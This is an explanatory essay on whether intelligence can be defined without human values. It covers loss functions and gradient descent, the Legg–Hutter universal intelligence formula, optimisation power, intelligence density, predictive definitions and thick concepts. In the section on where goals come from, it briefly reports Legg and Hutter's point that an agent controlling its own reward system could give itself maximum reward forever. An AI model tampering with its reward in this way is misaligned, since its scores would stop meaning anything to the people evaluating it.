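# Can artificial intelligence be defined without human values?

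## The question, and how a model is trained

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that do things people associate with intelligence, such as learning, reasoning and making decisions. The field has no agreed definition of intelligence, and neither does psychology. Chollet (2019) recalls in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that two dozen prominent psychologists asked to define it in the 1980s all gave somewhat different answers. Some researchers define intelligence in terms of what people can do. Others look for a definition that would fit any machine, animal or alien and would not depend on human judgement, but their critics doubt that this is possible.

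In 2024 Eli Hiton, a newcomer to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety, raised this question in a post titled *What are some posthumanist/more-than-human approaches to definitions of intelligence and agency?* Hiton noticed that definitions of intelligence tend to come down to an "ability to pursue objectives in a variety of situations", and suspected that they were tacitly based on human aims and circumstances. Hiton also doubted that a more intelligent being can do everything a less intelligent one can and more. Many creatures that we consider less intelligent than ourselves solve problems that we cannot. Hiton asked whether this line of questioning was fruitful or just a quibble over definitions.

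The wording is close to a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also expressed this idea mathematically, as reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. The definition doesn't mention humans. If human objectives enter, they do so when someone applies it, because a tester has to choose goals and environments and will tend to choose familiar ones.

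### What a definition is for

Whether this is a quibble depends on what a definition is for. At a minimum, it should separate intelligent systems from others. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* that without an agreed definition, nobody can test whether a system is intelligent. Researchers usually want to compare systems as well. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between concepts that classify ("intelligent or not"), compare ("more intelligent") and measure (an IQ score). Carnap thought measuring concepts were generally the most fruitful, since a quantity such as temperature can appear in many laws, but he also knew of psychological measures that were connected to nothing else and that researchers eventually dropped.

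Hiton's second doubt assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects this "linear model", on which all intelligent beings can be roughly ranked from less to more intelligent. If the model is wrong, we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from an excellent IQ score, and we can't conclude from a silly mistake that the machine is generally unintelligent.

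Definitions also affect how AI is built. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a word, from a working definition, which states how a research team intends to use it and so sets the team's goal. A team that mixes two working definitions may make design decisions that conflict in ways no technical fix can resolve. Definitions matter to lawmakers too, since governments are writing rules for "AI", and Wang cites the complaint that without a clear notion of what AI is, policymakers can hardly judge what it will soon be able to do.

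An anthropocentric definition refers to human abilities, tasks or judgements. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) cites Elaine Rich's definition of AI as the study of how to make computers do things at which people are, for now, better. Under this definition, a task leaves the field once machines do it better than people. Chen describes a related defect in IQ. Test designers compute the score from the spread of human results, so a machine's rise from 50 to 55 might be a large advance that looks trivial on a human scale. Human-centred habits of thought can also mislead when they are not part of any definition. Chollet points out that we take a strong chess player to be intelligent because a person can only get good at chess by using a general ability to learn, but a chess program may have acquired its skill another way.

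A definition of intelligence can still refer to humans without being faulty. Wang observes that the concept began as an attribute of people, so a definition that didn't fit an ordinary person would be about something else. He rejects definitions so human-centred that they rule out non-human intelligence. Chollet refers to humans deliberately, because he wants to measure specifically human-like general intelligence. He built his benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, on assumptions as close as he could get to innate human ones.

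### Three things called "value"

Writers on AI use the word "value" for three things. It can mean a number in an objective, which is the rule that scores a model's outputs in training. If a spam filter's error score on a batch of messages is 0.3, that number is a value. It can also mean a goal of the system. A delivery robot that finds another route whenever someone blocks the corridor behaves as though its goal were to reach the far end. Finally, it can mean a human judgement that something is good or matters, such as a radiologist's view that missing a case of pneumonia is worse than raising a false alarm.

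An engineer who shares the radiologist's view may try to write it into the objective by penalizing a missed case more heavily than a false alarm. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) studies this practice, using pneumonia X-rays as an example, and finds that it can make the results worse by the engineer's own standard. The heavier penalty pushes the model's choices in the intended direction, but it can also reduce how much the model learns from the images. A value judgement is therefore different from the number written to represent it, even when the same person supplies both.

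*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited alignment papers and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They had already excluded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, so the finding concerns work that is supposed to be about values. The terms are not hard to tell apart. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a person's preferences depend on how they currently understand the options, and goals are often strategies for pursuing some value.

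In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) thinks the numbers and the moral judgements are more closely related than engineers suppose. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, "value" is a technical term for a forecast of future reward. Roff argues that a program built to maximise reward follows the same logic as a utilitarian who chooses the act that yields the most pleasure, and that whoever designs the reward function decides whether the program serves or undermines the worth people see in the task. The parallel is only one of form, though, because maximising something does not in itself make it good. Roff allows for this by distinguishing the value a program computes for its next action from the worth people see in the goal.

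### Leaving out humans and leaving out values

People in this debate often conflate two claims about a definition: that it makes no reference to humans, and that it is value-free, meaning that it depends on no judgement about what is good, important or worth doing. Neither implies the other. "Intelligence is the ability to find out what is worth knowing" makes no reference to humans, but applying it requires someone to judge what is worth knowing. Wang describes a family of definitions on which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its internal structure resembles the human brain's. These definitions are anthropocentric, but an anatomist could score the resemblance without judging whether brains are good.

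One can object that someone still had to choose the brain as the model. Wang concedes something like this for every working definition, since researchers trade exactness against simplicity and other virtues and weigh these subjectively. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) goes further, holding that intelligence is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and that which technologies are worth building is also a question of values. But a value judgement can lead someone to adopt a definition without being part of the definition. The argument from training, which starts from how developers make present-day models, works only if the judgement is part of the definition.

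### Training with one weight

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, or weight, w. It multiplies its input x by w to produce the output y = wx. In this example, x is 2, w starts at 1, and the correct output, or target, is 3.

The model predicts 1 × 2 = 2, but the target is 3. A loss function turns this error into a score that training is meant to lower. In their introductory example in *Machine Learning*, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) use the squared loss, which subtracts the prediction from the target and squares the result. Here that gives (3 − 2)² = 1.

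Next comes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For the squared loss the formula is −2x(target − wx), which here gives −2 × 2 × 1 = −4. The minus sign means that a higher w would bring a lower loss. Gradient descent then moves w against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a small number called the learning rate:

new w = old w − learning rate × gradient = 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4

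The prediction is now 2.8 and the loss is 0.04. A second step changes w to 1.48 and reduces the loss to 0.0016. Further steps bring w closer to 1.5, where the prediction is exactly 3.

Now change the target to 1 and leave everything else alone.

| | Target 3 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2 | 2 |
| Loss | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | −4 | +4 |
| New w | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| New prediction | 2.8 | 1.2 |
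| New loss | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The target determines whether w goes up or down. The procedure raises w for one target and lowers it for the other, using the same rule, and it works equally well in both cases.

In practice, developers average the loss over many examples, so the form of the loss also matters. Suppose three examples share the input 2 but have targets 3, 3 and 9. No single w fits all three. Under the squared loss, the best prediction is the mean, 5. If the developer uses the absolute size of each error instead, the best prediction is the median, 3. Duarte and colleagues note that the squared loss is very sensitive to outliers. Whoever chooses between the two losses is therefore deciding how much the 9 should count.

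A neural network has many weights arranged in layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a weight near the input affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation calculates how the loss changes with each weight by working backwards from the loss one layer at a time, multiplying rates of change (the chain rule of calculus). For example, a two-layer network might compute y = w₂ × (w₁ × x), with x = 2, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and the target again 3. The first layer puts out 4 and the second 2, and the loss changes at a rate of −2 per unit of y. The gradient for w₂ is this rate times the 4 that entered its layer, or −2 × 4 = −8. The gradient for w₁ is the same rate times w₂ and x, or −2 × 0.5 × 2 = −2. A small change in w₂ affects the loss four times as much as an equal change in w₁. Backpropagation only computes these gradients, and gradient descent then adjusts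 each weight in proportion to its gradient. The same method works for networks with billions of weights, including language models, whose target in the first round of training is the next piece of a text.

### The argument from training

Some people conclude from all this that nobody can define AI without values. Laid out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Developers train today's AI models to lower a loss, or, what comes to the same thing, to raise a reward.
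2. A loss ranks states: it scores some outputs or outcomes as better than others.
3. Someone chose that ranking.
4. Choosing a ranking is a value judgement.
5. So no definition of intelligence that covers these models is value-free.

The opening premise is uncontroversial as a description of neural networks. It does not cover programs whose rules engineers wrote by hand, and it does not rule out other ways of producing intelligence.

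A loss ranks states almost by definition. *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019) describes a loss as encoding the disadvantage of one solution compared with others, and *Learning by Design* (2021) adds that the objective thereby determines which version of a model counts as successful. People dispute the word "better". In the example above, w = 1.4 has a lower loss than w = 1 when the target is 3 and a higher loss when the target is 1, and in both cases "better" means only "has a lower loss". *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) treats the objective function as only a proxy for what people want. If so, ranking states by loss can give a different order from ranking them by worth.

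A person usually chooses the ranking by picking the loss, though not always directly. *Problem Learning* (2021) describes systems that automatically assemble a loss function from basic operations and sometimes improve on the ones that people designed. A natural reply is that the automatic search also needs a standard for preferring one candidate to another, and that a person supplied it. It is harder to say whether someone chose the targets. In Duarte and colleagues' introductory example, a network learns to tell electrons from protons in a particle detector, using labels from a simulator that records which particle it generated. A physicist decided that the distinction was worth learning, but no physicist decided which answer was right in a given case.

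The most disputed premise is that choosing a ranking is a value judgement. In its favour, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that different losses may correspond to different goals, and recommends considering a loss that penalises harmful errors where safety is at stake. Choosing such a loss looks like a judgement about harm. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) extends the claim to the whole discipline, arguing that even the rise of deep learning was not a straightforwardly objective process. That argument is about which kinds of model researchers favour, so it bears only indirectly on the choice of a loss.

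A case against the premise comes from Hodson, Over and colleagues (2022), who hold in *How to select an objective function using information theory* that the best objective is the one that loses the least information, and that modellers can compare candidates by calculation. Duarte and colleagues likewise point out that common losses follow mathematically from a probabilistic approach. For instance, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and looking for the most probable fit gives the squared loss. On this view, a modeller who has described the noise correctly has little left to choose. A defender of the premise can answer that wanting to lose as little information as possible is already a preference for accuracy over other things.

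The dispute then depends on whether accuracy counts as a value. Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values, such as accuracy, from moral and political ones, and for a long time many of them held that only epistemic values had a legitimate place in science. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that this ideal has lost support since 2000. If accuracy counts, the premise is nearly always true but rather weak, because it would make even a table of atomic masses value-laden. If only moral and social judgements count, the premise holds for the pneumonia detector, whose errors are weighted, but is doubtful for the particle classifier.

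Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Greyhound breeders value speed, and their choices shaped the animal, but the definition of speed doesn't depend on what they value. In general, the values that guide how a thing is made need not be part of the definition of what it can do. Sritriratanarak and Garcia similarly propose to define intelligence only by externally observing what a system does, which would make a model's training history irrelevant to the definition. A defender of the argument would have to show that intelligence, unlike speed, cannot be measured without first saying what counts as doing well.

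## The case that intelligence can be defined without human values

Defenders of a value-free definition can agree that measuring intelligence requires first saying what counts as doing well, but they argue that the standard can be the system's own goal, whatever that is. Someone who calls a safecracker clever means that he is good at getting into safes, and is not approving of burglary. In the same way, they argue, calling a machine intelligent means that it is good at reaching its goals, and whether anyone should want it to reach them is a separate question. Such definitions refer to a goal of the system, often represented by a number, but they contain no human judgement that the goal is a good one.

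*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes a definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence": "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help someone reach a goal, such as physical strength. Two swimmers may choose the same route across a river, even if only the stronger one reaches the other side. McCarthy added that intelligence of various kinds and degrees occurs in people, many animals and some machines, so his definition does not make people the standard.

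McCarthy puts no restriction on the goals. He also gives no way to compare two systems. If one program plays chess well and another runs a greenhouse well, we can't tell from his wording which is more intelligent.

### From human definitions to a general one

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. The Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's, was no use to them because it tests for humanness. To pass, a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. In one contest a judge mistook a human for a machine, explaining afterwards that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

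They began instead with ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by well-known psychologists. David Wechsler, whose IQ tests became the standard, defined it as the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg preferred the term "successful intelligence", which he defined as the skill of achieving whatever one wants in life, such as getting good grades or playing basketball well.

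Legg and Hutter found that all ten definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. The definitions also include some notion of success or profit, which implies a goal, but they don't specify which goal. The psychologists' emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter combine these features when they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

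Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves out specific abilities and goals. A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning as parts of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead treat such abilities as causes of intelligence, which a machine might produce by means that no human has. They also decline to name a goal that every intelligent being must have, not even survival or reproduction. If success were measured by number of offspring, they remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

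A definition can leave out features of its sources, so one distilled from ten descriptions of people need not itself be a description of people. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, described intelligence as a faculty of the utmost importance for practical life. That is a judgement about what matters, and nothing in Legg and Hutter's general definition corresponds to it. However, the ten descriptions agree partly because Legg and Hutter picked ones they thought were similar.

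### Why the definition needs a reward

An agent has to get its goal from somewhere. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. A tester could explain the goal in words, but this assumes that the agent understands language, and even dogs and cats can't follow such an explanation. Legg and Hutter instead use rewards, as an animal trainer does. At each turn the agent receives a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its current situation is, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can. Although the agent's goal in this narrow sense is always the same, a tester can set any broader goal by attaching reward to it, such as winning a game, solving a puzzle or sitting still.

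"Good" is a value here only in the numerical sense, so a tester can reward an agent for sitting still without thinking that sitting still is worthwhile. Testing by reward has a drawback that animal psychologists know well, which is that a low score may mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the arrangement with the Two Coins Game. Before two 50-cent coins settle, a player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and everything else, including the rule about who gets the coins, is part of the environment. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins, another guess may be better. If each coin lands heads four times in five, two heads come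 up 64 per cent of the time, and a player who keeps count will eventually switch to guessing two.

Now suppose that the coins are fair again but that wrong guesses win the money.

| Guess | Chance of being right | Average win if right guesses pay | Average win if wrong guesses pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | 1/4 | $0.25 | $0.75 |
| One head | 1/2 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Two heads | 1/4 | $0.25 | $0.75 |

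Only the payout rule has changed, and with it the goal. Always guessing one has therefore gone from the best policy to the worst. An intelligent player would notice which rule was in force and do well under either. By Legg and Hutter's definition, success at guessing wrongly on purpose is as much a sign of intelligence as success at guessing correctly.

### The formula

To get a single score, Legg and Hutter had to combine an agent's results in many environments. Their formula is:

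Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

They call the score, Υ, the agent's universal intelligence. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything the agent has observed, received and done so far. It doesn't matter what produces these choices, which could be a program or a person pushing buttons. A model's training history is therefore irrelevant, as it is in Sritriratanarak and Garcia's proposal.

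The letter μ stands for an environment, which gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Games of chance qualify, because a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. Legg and Hutter think this is the largest reasonable set, and they argue that no law of standard physics falls outside it.

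V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. Limiting this total to 1 helps deal with the question of how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by about 936 to 900. Which agent did better depends on how much one cares about the near future. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then someone has to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing one by capping the total and letting each environment spread its rewards over time in its own way, which moves the preference between sooner and later out of the formula and into the environments.

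The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the environment's weight. Weights are needed because infinitely many environments can't all count equally in a finite sum. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a particular universal computer, called the reference machine. The choice of reference machine can affect which of two agents scores higher. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

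If only two environments existed, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earned 1.0 in the complex environment and 0.1 in the simple one would score 0.1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.044. A generalist that earned 0.5 in both would score about 0.078. For the same reason, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

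Legg and Hutter also rank other simple agents to check that the order makes sense. An agent that remembers its last two moves scores higher than one that remembers only the last, because it can learn, for example, that alternating between moves brings more reward. An agent that looks two steps ahead does better still. It will climb a playground slide for no immediate reward because the ride down brings more reward than resting at the bottom. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, ranks highest, though no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they think some learning algorithms might score about as well. They would hardly be unsure of this if they had built the measure around human abilities.

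Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They consider the razor so important that an intelligent choice can sometimes be the unsuccessful one. In one example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth, when it gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live, but "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

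A preference for simple explanations is a standard of good reasoning, so the formula contains a value if epistemic values count. A moral or social value is harder to find. Legg and Hutter claim that the measure depends on no subjective criteria and is "in no way anthropocentric", and they have a good case as far as goals are concerned. The sum includes environments that reward an agent for healing simulated patients and others that reward it for poisoning them, and an agent would raise its score by learning to do either. Nobody can calculate a measure this general, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and suggest that testers approximate it by trying an agent in a large sample of environments.

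### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, proposed a measure in 2008 that applies to a single outcome. It starts from all the outcomes that could have occurred, in the order in which the system prefers them. One then asks what share of these outcomes rank at least as high as the one that the system achieved:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes that rank at least as high ÷ all possible outcomes)

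Ten on-off switches, for example, have 1,024 possible settings. If a system reaches the setting that ranks highest in its order of preference, the share of settings that rank at least as high is 1 in 1,024, and its optimisation power is 10 bits. If it reaches the setting ranked fourth, the share is 4 in 1,024 and its optimisation power is 8 bits. If the ranking is reversed, the setting that was best becomes the worst, so every setting ranks at least as high and reaching it is worth 0 bits.

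Nobody else has to share the system's ranking, although an observer has to infer it from what the system does. A large number of bits means that the system has brought about an outcome that ranks high in its own ordering and was unlikely to happen by chance, whether or not that outcome is good.

The measure depends on how small a target the system hit, but a small target is not always hard to hit. A walker can find the top of a smooth hill by going uphill at every step, while someone trying to open a combination lock with as many settings as the hill has places to stand has no such guide. A system can also score well by brute force, because trying every setting will always find the best one. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes optimisation power from intelligence, which he takes to be the efficient use of time, computing power and other resources in optimising. For example, a man who loses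 his limbs has less power over the world but is no less intelligent.

Legg and Hutter don't want efficiency in the definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make us think it more intelligent than the person. Those who include efficiency disagree with them about what intelligence is, but both sides can leave the choice of goal open.

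### A measure with no goal in it

Some researchers have tried to do without goals altogether. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes to measure the "intelligence density" of a system S:

I(S) = log N(S) ÷ C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other. C(S) is the length of the system's complete description, including its program and data.

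Multiplication illustrates the formula. By Choi's estimate, a stored table of the products of single digits takes about 700 bits and has a density of about 0.01. A table for numbers of up to two digits takes a hundred times as much space, but the logarithm of the number of outputs only doubles, so the density falls steeply. The method children learn at school needs only the small table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits, and it works for numbers of any length. Its density for two n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, which grows without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain when its density grows in this way, and that a system whose description has to grow with its outputs has only memorised.

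Legg and Hutter disagree with Choi about a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Legg and Hutter ignore how a system works inside, so they would count an absurdly large table as highly intelligent if it coped with a wide range of environments. Choi would consider it barely intelligent. The machine would need 10^400 entries to store one reply to every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so its density, which is how Choi measures intelligence, would be practically zero.

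Choi responds to the objection that intelligence requires goals by arguing that the formula measures the capacity that makes reaching goals possible, so nobody has to specify any. The formula also does not refer to correctness. In Choi's view, a system whose density grows without limit but whose answers are wrong is a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser.

The formula then counts too much as knowing. A short program that repeats whatever anyone types meets the condition, because longer inputs give it ever more independent outputs while its description stays the same size. It even has a higher density than the school method of multiplication, since repeating text takes fewer rules than multiplying. Choi discusses a similar case, a source of truly random numbers, and concedes that it technically satisfies the criterion. He answers that correctness decides whether such a capacity is directed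 at a domain. Elsewhere in the paper, he also describes knowing as the ability to produce correct outputs across an unlimited range of inputs.

This answer reintroduces a standard, and the kind of standard depends on the domain. In multiplication, the rules of arithmetic determine which outputs are correct, and nobody has to judge what is worth doing. In conversation, Choi himself says, a response is correct relative to an evaluator's judgement. For style and other matters of taste, he suggests that a set of recorded human preferences could serve as the standard, as arithmetic does for multiplication. The formula itself still contains no goals, but Choi can't use it alone to tell intelligence from noise.

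### Prediction and benefit

Defining intelligence as the ability to predict may seem a better way to avoid goals, because events determine whether a prediction is correct, as the weather does for a forecast of rain. This view draws heavily on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what is happening around it and corrects its errors. Chen sees advantages in the view because it is simple, it suits both people and machines, and testers can easily check whether a prediction came true.

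Chen nevertheless thinks prediction alone is not enough, because it leaves out what an intelligent being does with its predictions. If intelligence were only prediction, two people who both foresee rain would be equally intelligent, even if only one takes an umbrella. Weather-forecasting systems would also count as intelligent, which most people would deny. A student may realise she is going to be late for class, but this prediction doesn't explain why she should run.

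Chen's alternative is the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and assigning a value to the states they would lead to. Suppose two people both expect a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses at a reasonable price and makes a fortune by renting them out when demand is high. The second person gains far more from the same prediction. The benefit can also go to someone else, as when a parent works hard to give the family a better life.

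Chen's hypothesis assigns values to states, which a definition based on prediction seemed to avoid. Chen admits that gainability is partly subjective, and notes that other researchers leave it out largely for this reason. In one of Chen's examples, an animal licks its wound. An observer who believes that licking helps the wound heal will see intelligent behaviour, and one who expects an infection will not. These observers disagree about a fact, but both think that healing would be good for the animal. A better example of subjectivity is that collecting marshmallows is intelligent if one is willing to trade them. Here the desire belongs to the collector, and an observer can recognise the intelligence without wanting any marshmallows. If we understand benefit in this way, the hypothesis is close to McCarthy's definition, with prediction as how a system reaches its goals.

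It also implies that a system with no benefit to pursue can't be intelligent, however good its forecasts are. Chen concludes that the AI agents now in commercial use aren't intelligent.

Someone who prefers the purely predictive definition can reject the extension and accept that weather-forecasting systems are intelligent. Even then, observing the weather can establish only whether it rained, not whether rain was the right thing to predict or whether one large error is worse than several small ones, which is again the choice between squared loss and absolute loss. Chen observes that people can choose what to predict, while current AI systems work on a target that someone else has set.

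### Software and the machine that runs it

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, thinks that measures of software intelligence have a problem even before the question of goals comes up. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, and the same string of ones and zeros may steer a robot left on one machine and right on another. A claim about how intelligent some software is must therefore include the interpreter. Bennett argues that a claim without one is subjective, however mathematical it looks. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after the older idea that the mind is a separate substance from the body.

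Bennett's remedy is to describe the system, its body and its surroundings as parts of one environment, rather than treat the agent as software that acts on the world from outside. He characterises the system by its behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, and defines intelligence as the ability to generalise, which for him includes identifying causes and adapting to new circumstances. Legg and Hutter favour short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language it is in. Of the policies that fit the examples so far, Bennett favours the one compatible with the most possible behaviours, which he calls the weakest. He regards his definition as objective because it compares policies by what they allow a system to do, not by how many symbols it takes to write them down.

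Even if Bennett is right about this, his definition would still depend on tasks. In his framework, a task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct for them, and a system generalises if it keeps producing correct outputs for new inputs. His answer to the question of which machine reads the program does not tell us what makes an output correct.

### Where the goal comes from

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) acknowledge a similar gap in their own account. They allow that an agent without any goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but point out that its intelligence would have no observable consequences. They also say that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents. A burnt finger is bad for its owner because humans have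 a built-in system that interprets it as pain.

They therefore think a fully accurate account would have three parts. Besides the agent and its environment, there would be a goal system, which reads the environment's state and gives out rewards. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment. They don't give the agent complete control of the goal system, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, much as a person might take drugs, and the scores would be meaningless.

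The Legg–Hutter formula doesn't require anyone to supply a goal, because it already covers every computable way of giving out reward within the limit. This brings it closer than the others to being neutral between goals. But anyone comparing two actual machines has to test them on some goals and not others. Similarly, Yudkowsky's measure gives no number until someone has identified a ranking, and Chen's definition requires some states to be better than others for somebody.

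Intelligence can depend on a goal in this way and still be a matter of fact. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, it can be a fact that a system is good at reaching a certain goal, whether or not any human shares that goal. But the goal has to be there before anyone can state the fact. In the Two Coins Game, for example, no guess is better than another until there is a rule for who gets the coins.

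## The case that the concept of intelligence contains human values

Under McCarthy's definition and Legg and Hutter's, intelligence depends on how well a system reaches a goal, which is a matter of fact once someone names the goal. Several philosophers object that this isn't what people mean by "intelligent". A teacher who calls a pupil intelligent is describing how the pupil learns and reasons, but she is also praising him. These philosophers hold that the praise is part of the concept, and that people's values determine which abilities deserve it.

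### Thick concepts

Thick concepts both describe and evaluate, whereas "square" only describes, and "good" evaluates a thing while barely describing it. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) gives "open-minded" as an example. Calling someone open-minded describes how they react to new evidence and also praises them by a standard of how people ought to form beliefs. "Health" is another thick concept. The World Health Organization defines it as complete physical, mental and social well-being, so a doctor applying the definition would need both facts about the patient and a view of what it is to be well.

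Much of this argument comes from *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2002). Her definition of a thick concept, which Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025) quote in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, has three parts. Facts guide how people apply the concept, so nobody is open-minded merely because we like them. The concept also lets people draw conclusions about what is good or what someone ought to do. Finally, people's interests and values determine which things it applies to.

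Gardeners group dandelions, brambles and self-sown oak seedlings together as weeds because they don't want them, although the plants have little in common botanically. If intelligence is like this, its component abilities belong together because of what people care about, and a definition that ignored human concerns would not pick out the same abilities.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li apply the argument only to intelligence as a matter of degree, as in "this model is more intelligent than that one", and not to intelligence as a kind of thing, as in "intelligent life on other planets". Their evidence is that experts disagree about which abilities belong to intelligence, and that ideas about this vary between and within cultures. Following Anderson, they attribute the disagreement to differences in values. But disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, since astronomers argued for years about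 whether Pluto was a planet even though their ethical views didn't differ much.

The uses of intelligence tests are better evidence. Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first one in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties, so it tested the abilities that schools demanded. British schools later used such tests to sort children into more and less academic streams, and doctors use cognitive tests to detect the onset of dementia. In each case, the test's purpose helps determine which abilities it covers. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say the same about the tasks in AI benchmarks.

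### Spearman's g

Some psychologists try to avoid the problem by replacing the everyday word "intelligence" with a statistical quantity. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham proposed in 2019 that researchers should study Spearman's g because its boundaries are simply a matter of "statistical observation". Spearman's g is the hidden factor that would explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

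Suppose that many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles. A correlation of 1 between two tests would mean that scores on one perfectly predict scores on the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean no such relation. The results are:

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 0.56 |

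If a single factor explains the overlap, each test has a correlation with that factor, called its loading, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles fit all three results (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and so on). The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, so the factor accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in vocabulary scores and 49 per cent in puzzle scores. According to research that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite, g accounts for up to nearly half of the variation in actual IQ scores.

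Computing g does not require anyone to judge that a large vocabulary is worth having. But the calculation finds whatever the chosen tests have in common. If tests of sprinting, jumping and throwing had the same correlations, the same arithmetic would yield the same loadings, and we would call the factor athletic ability. A psychologist therefore has to decide which tests are tests of intelligence before computing g.

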